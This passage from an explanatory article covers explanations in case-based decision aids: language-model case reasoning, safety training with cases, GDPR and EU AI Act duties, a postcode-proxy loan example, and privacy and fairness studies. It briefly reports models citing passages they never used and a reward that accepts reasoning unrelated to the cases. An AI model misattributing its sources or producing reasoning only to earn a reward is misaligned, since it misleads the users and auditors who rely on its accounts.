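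In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether a new credit card applicant's factors cover those of each past application, and also lists the factors they share. AA-CBR, a method that treats cases as arguments, then applies fixed rules to reach the decision. A bank employee could object that the model had missed "stable employment" in an old application. On invented applications, this approach did better than putting everything into one prompt only when the new application had many factors, so the clearer record can come with lower accuracy.

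*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses cases to shape a model during training. Its method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, gives the model a few short safety principles with illustrative cases and has it reason about harmful requests. Training rewards the model for refusing with some reasoning and penalises it for complying. When there was no attempt to trick the models, compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 10.3 to 6.3 per cent for one small model and from 25.8 to 9.0 per cent for another. Both models also answered slightly more harmless requests.

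An auditor can inspect the illustrative cases and the model's written reasoning. Jin and colleagues found this reasoning generally sound when the model correctly refused, so the reward depends only on whether some reasoning is present. Reasoning unrelated to the cases would therefore earn the same reward. After training, the cases influence the model through its weights, so an auditor can no longer test a case's influence by removing it from the prompt. She would have to retrain the model without it.

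### Finding similar training data

Training data can influence an answer even when the prompt contains no past cases. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, comes with a tool for finding related training text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) designed the model to show which words in the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training passages resemble the output.

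The concept explanation breaks the model's score for each possible next word into an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. If the score is 5, for instance, named concepts might contribute 3, unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. This sum could show that a concept such as consumer refunds affected an answer, but not which past case in the prompt introduced it. The word-level explanation might come closer to identifying the case, since an operator could add up the scores for the words in each past case and compare the totals with the results of a label swap.

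The explanation by training data supports a weaker claim. Madsen and colleagues state that it shows similarity but does not establish that a passage influenced the output. Estimating what would have happened without a passage takes too much computation at this scale. This caveat helps because a list of "sources" next to an answer would otherwise look like a list of causes.

Even the similarity scores are approximate. Madsen and colleagues say that the scores are meaningful if they reflect how the model itself represents text, and that this is guaranteed when the same network produces both the representations and the predictions. But in their implementation, a different model produced the embeddings of the training passages, and a small additional network converts Steerling's representation into that model's format. An error in the conversion could bring up passages that are not similar in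 Steerling's own representation.

### Do sources make people trust the right answer?

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested how people respond to explanations of retrieval-based answers. They showed 21 online workers pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, for example because it drew on relevant passages while the other came from the model's memory. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation, such as a list of supporting passages. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them.

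That is a large improvement, but people still didn't favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Judging by their comments, some preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave practical advice, and others relied on what they already knew. Several dismissed sources as unnecessary for subjective questions. Borderline decisions about refunds or benefits also require judgement, so users may pay less attention to the evidence in the decisions where past cases have the most influence.

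The explanations in this study were always truthful. When an answer came from the model's memory, participants were told that it had no traceable origin. The models Abbas and colleagues tested gave no such warning and usually cited a passage anyway. The study shows that people can use a truthful statement about where an answer came from, but it does not show whether they would notice a citation to a case the model never used.

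## What do the law and the people affected require?

In the European Union, people can already demand an explanation when an automated system refuses them a loan. The rules that should help a bank clerk understand the same system don't apply until December 2027. American lenders have long had to give refused applicants specific reasons. None of these rules was written specifically for case-based aids, so it takes some interpretation to say what a lender using one would have to show.

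### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

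She had received readable weights that apparently did not produce the decision. The Court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one, the agency had to explain the difference. The ruling comes close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful to the system that made the decision. A lender could breach that requirement by displaying weights that a separate program estimated afterwards, if the real system works differently.

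An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also asked for the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The judges in Luxembourg did not adopt this list as a minimum. They held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. They suggested that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data about her would have changed the result. That would help her contest the decision, but it would not let her audit the weights. She could learn that a higher income would have secured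 the contract without knowing whether income deserved so much weight.

Companies also can't refuse an explanation just by calling the weights a trade secret. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

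### When a clerk makes the final decision

This part of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when a clerk is involved. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that for the rule not to apply, the clerk must have the training and authority to depart from the recommendation. The Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's decision depends heavily on it. But according to a widespread view, the rule does not apply if someone properly reviews each case, even if that person trusts the system too much. Since people often miss an aid's errors, this leaves many applicants with less protection than they might expect.

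Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the result. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. The list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the Dutch bank's map of similar alerts would probably fall outside it.

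Two other articles concern the people who use the system. Article 13, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the individual overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of overreliance and interpret the output correctly.

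A clerk who could do all this could do much of what auditing the weights requires. But the provider only has to enable it "as appropriate and proportionate", which does not specify how many wrong weights a clerk should be able to find. Showing only past cases that agree with the advice seems a poor way to meet this duty.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review confirms that the 2027 date covers credit assessment.

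Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards.

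Together, these provisions suggest that a lender using an existing aid does not yet owe applicants an Article 86 explanation, and may not owe one after December 2027 either if the aid's design stays the same. The exemption could then depend on whether learning new weights from new records counts as a significant change. Public authorities can't rely on it indefinitely, because systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030.

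| Rule | Who it helps | What it requires | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Applicant | An explanation of how an automated decision actually used her data | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Clerk | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Lender | Output that the lender can interpret | No, from December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Clerk | The means to oversee the system and detect anomalies | No, from December 2027 for credit |
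| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear, probably not for existing systems |
| US Regulation B | Applicant | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | Yes |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that Article 4 no longer requires lenders to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and now requires them only to support their staff's learning.

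A new rule could also help auditors by letting lenders exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. A lender could, for example, test whether postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The rule does not require anyone to look for bias, and it allows this use of sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The lender must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

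### "You resemble these past defaulters"

The nurse from the earlier example lives in the northern district, where a factory closure caused many borrowers to default. In this example, the lender's aid gives postcode a weight of 0.6 and income and debt 0.2 each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nurse's income is 0.5 and debt is 0.3. The case base holds six past borrowers, and the aid follows the majority of the nearest three.

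| Borrower | District | Income | Debt | Outcome | Distance from the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 0.4 | 0.4 | Defaulted | 0.04 |
| 2 | North | 0.3 | 0.4 | Defaulted | 0.06 |
| 3 | North | 0.7 | 0.6 | Defaulted | 0.10 |
| 4 | South | 0.5 | 0.3 | Repaid | 0.60 |
| 5 | South | 0.5 | 0.4 | Repaid | 0.62 |
| 6 | South | 0.6 | 0.3 | Repaid | 0.62 |

The lender refuses the loan and shows her the first three borrowers. If the aid had ignored postcode, the nearest three would have been the southern borrowers, who all repaid. No change to her income or debt would have helped, because together they can add at most 0.4 to a distance, while a different district always adds 0.6.

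A chart of what each feature adds to the three displayed distances would not show how postcode affected the decision. Postcode adds nothing to those distances because the nurse and the three defaulters live in the same district, so a clerk who read the chart might tell her that the problem was her income and debt. Postcode caused the refusal by keeping the southern borrowers off the list, and the clerk can see this only by comparing the displayed cases with those left out.

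In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Telling her "You resemble these past defaulters" would therefore probably not be enough. Like "your score was too low", it gives the result of a comparison without naming the factors behind it. The lender would have to name postcode or place of residence, but would not have to explain why her district counted against her. The commentary does not require lenders to say how or why a factor hurt an applicant, so she might learn the true reason and still not understand it.

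The commentary also suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. In a similar comparison here, the southern borrowers' average income (0.53) and average debt (0.33) are almost the same as the nurse's, so the district stands out. The comparison would be much harder if the aid used an embedding whose dimensions have no names. But in 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

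Under the GDPR, the lender could tell her that the aid would have recommended approval if she had lived in the southern district. This explanation is short and true, and it gives her something to contest. She could reply that she never worked at the factory and still has her job.

The clerk needs to see more than the applicant does. Borrower 4 should appear next to the three defaulters, with a note that he differs from the nurse only in district. The clerk could then ask why the district matters, check the nurse's employment and approve the loan, if the lender allows this.

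A regulator needs all the weights, the case base, the training records and the version of the aid that made the recommendation. With these, it could set the postcode weight to zero, rerun thousands of old applications and see who would have received a different answer. Neither the clerk nor the nurse could find this out from a single refusal.

### Whose record is on the screen?

The three defaulters never agreed to appear in the nurse's refusal letter. If she lives in a small town, she may recognise a neighbour from his income, debts and missed payments, even if the letter leaves out his name. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postal code, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans uniquely.

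Explanations can reveal private information even when they show no past cases. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, describe how an attacker can use a model's outputs, or scores for how much each feature mattered, to infer whether someone's record was in the training data. For a model trained on patients with a particular disease, that would reveal a diagnosis. The standard protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the results. A method $F$ provides it if

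$$\Pr[F(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[F(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give more protection. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, a result that has a 10 per cent chance without someone's record can have at most about an 11 per cent chance with it.

Displaying a real case can't meet this standard. Suppose the aid always shows the nurse Borrower 1's record when it is in the case base. The chance of seeing the record is 1 if it is in the case base and 0 if it isn't, so $\delta$ would have to be 1, which means no protection. Manna and Sett point out that any explanation calculated from a differentially private model is also private, but this doesn't apply to an aid that goes back to the original records for a case to display.

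A deeper conflict exists between differential privacy and faithfulness. An auditor can show that a case mattered by deleting it and seeing the output change, but differential privacy makes such changes hard to detect. The better it hides each borrower's effect, the less the lender can truthfully say that a particular borrower's case explains the refusal.

Redaction, the simplest remedy, keeps the real cases but hides or blurs some details. Rounding an income from 0.41 to 0.4 loses little information. Hiding the district would remove the one feature that decided the nurse's application, but the district is also one of the details most likely to identify a neighbour. If the lender has to hide a decisive feature of a past case, it should at least say that this feature affected the match.

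Synthetic cases are artificial records that resemble real ones. Averaging the three defaulters would give a northern borrower whose income and debt are both 0.47. Showing this record protects the three better, but no such person defaulted, and the average hides that one of them earned much more than the nurse. If the aid made its prediction from the real borrowers, deleting the synthetic one would not change the prediction, so displaying it is a post-hoc explanation. The lender could make the display faithful by letting the aid predict only from synthetic cases, but the predictions could then get worse, especially for unusual applicants whom those cases represent badly.

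Prototypes have a similar drawback. If the aid really compares each applicant with a few learned representatives, showing them accurately reflects how it works. But a prototype copied from one person's record doesn't protect that person's privacy, and ProtoPNet's prototypes come from individual training images. A prototype that averages hundreds of borrowers is safer, but it has no history of its own that the clerk could look up to discover the factory closure.

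The best solution is probably to give different people different information. The nurse can learn which factors decided the result and what would have changed it, without seeing anyone else's record. The clerk, who has a duty of confidentiality, can see lightly redacted cases, and the regulator can see everything. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already allows something similar, because it lets an authority examine data that the applicant may not see.

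### What people think of being compared with others

In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues studied how people react to such explanations, using invented decisions such as those on loans and car insurance. They compared four styles of explanation: how much each factor counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same categories. The case-based version described one earlier customer and what had happened to her.

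Researchers interviewed 19 people and ran two online experiments. When 325 participants each saw only one style of explanation, the style made no clear difference to how just they thought the decisions were. When 65 others saw several styles, they tended to rate the case-based explanations as less just. Some interviewees objected to being judged by generalisations from other people.

In 2019 Jonathan Dodge and colleagues asked 160 online workers how fair they found predictions, based on the COMPAS data, that defendants would reoffend. Their case-based explanation gave the number of people in the training data who were identical to the defendant and the share of them who had reoffended. Participants considered this explanation less fair than some other styles of explanation. An explanation of what would have changed the prediction was better at exposing unfair treatment of individuals, for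 example when a different race would have led to a different prediction.

A later study of automated loan decisions, published by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues in 2022, found that people felt better informed when they received more kinds of explanation, and that they wanted advice they could act on. The study did not include past cases, but seeing three past defaulters does not give the nurse such advice.

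Real applicants usually receive only one explanation, so the larger of Binns and colleagues' experiments is probably the better guide to how they would react. But the participants in these studies judged decisions that did not affect them, and someone who has just been refused a mortgage may react differently.

A low fairness rating doesn't always mean the explanation is faulty. The nurse has good reason to feel unfairly treated when she learns that the aid compared her with laid-off factory workers. If the lender chose an explanation style that applicants found more acceptable, fewer of them might contest bad decisions. Developers should therefore also measure how often people object to wrong decisions.

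### Explanation or proven performance?

Some researchers think that in medicine, whether a system works matters more than whether it can be explained. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and this was justified because experience and trials showed its effects. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful tests of an aid's accuracy and benefits rather than an explanation of its reasoning.

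In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued that current post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to justify decisions about individual patients and can give doctors false confidence. The experiments in which users followed wrong advice despite an explanation support this concern. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

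Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explainability out of clinical decision aids threatens core values in medicine, including patients' autonomy. An example published by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015 gives a more practical reason for explainability. Models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records only because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. Sending them home on the advice of such a model could have killed some of them, even though the model predicted the recorded outcomes well. Doctors could spot the problem because one kind of model displayed the effect of asthma in a readable form.

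London's supporters could answer that the hospital should have tested whether patients do better when doctors use the model, rather than how well it predicts deaths under existing care. A good trial would measure this, but its overall result might still not show harm to a small group, such as patients with a rare lung disease. A lung specialist might notice the problem when the aid kept matching these patients with people who didn't have the disease.

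The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for an aid that keeps learning. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while an aid's case base and weights can change every month. A trial of last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's, so the hospital would have to keep testing.

Performance tests are stronger evidence than explanations for deciding whether a hospital should use an aid at all, because people can find an explanation convincing even when the advice is wrong. Explanations are more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if they are faithful and the reader knows what to look for. Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs an explanation, however well the aid performs. If the lender told the nurse that its aid was right about 95 per cent of applicants, she still wouldn't know that she needed to tell it about her job.
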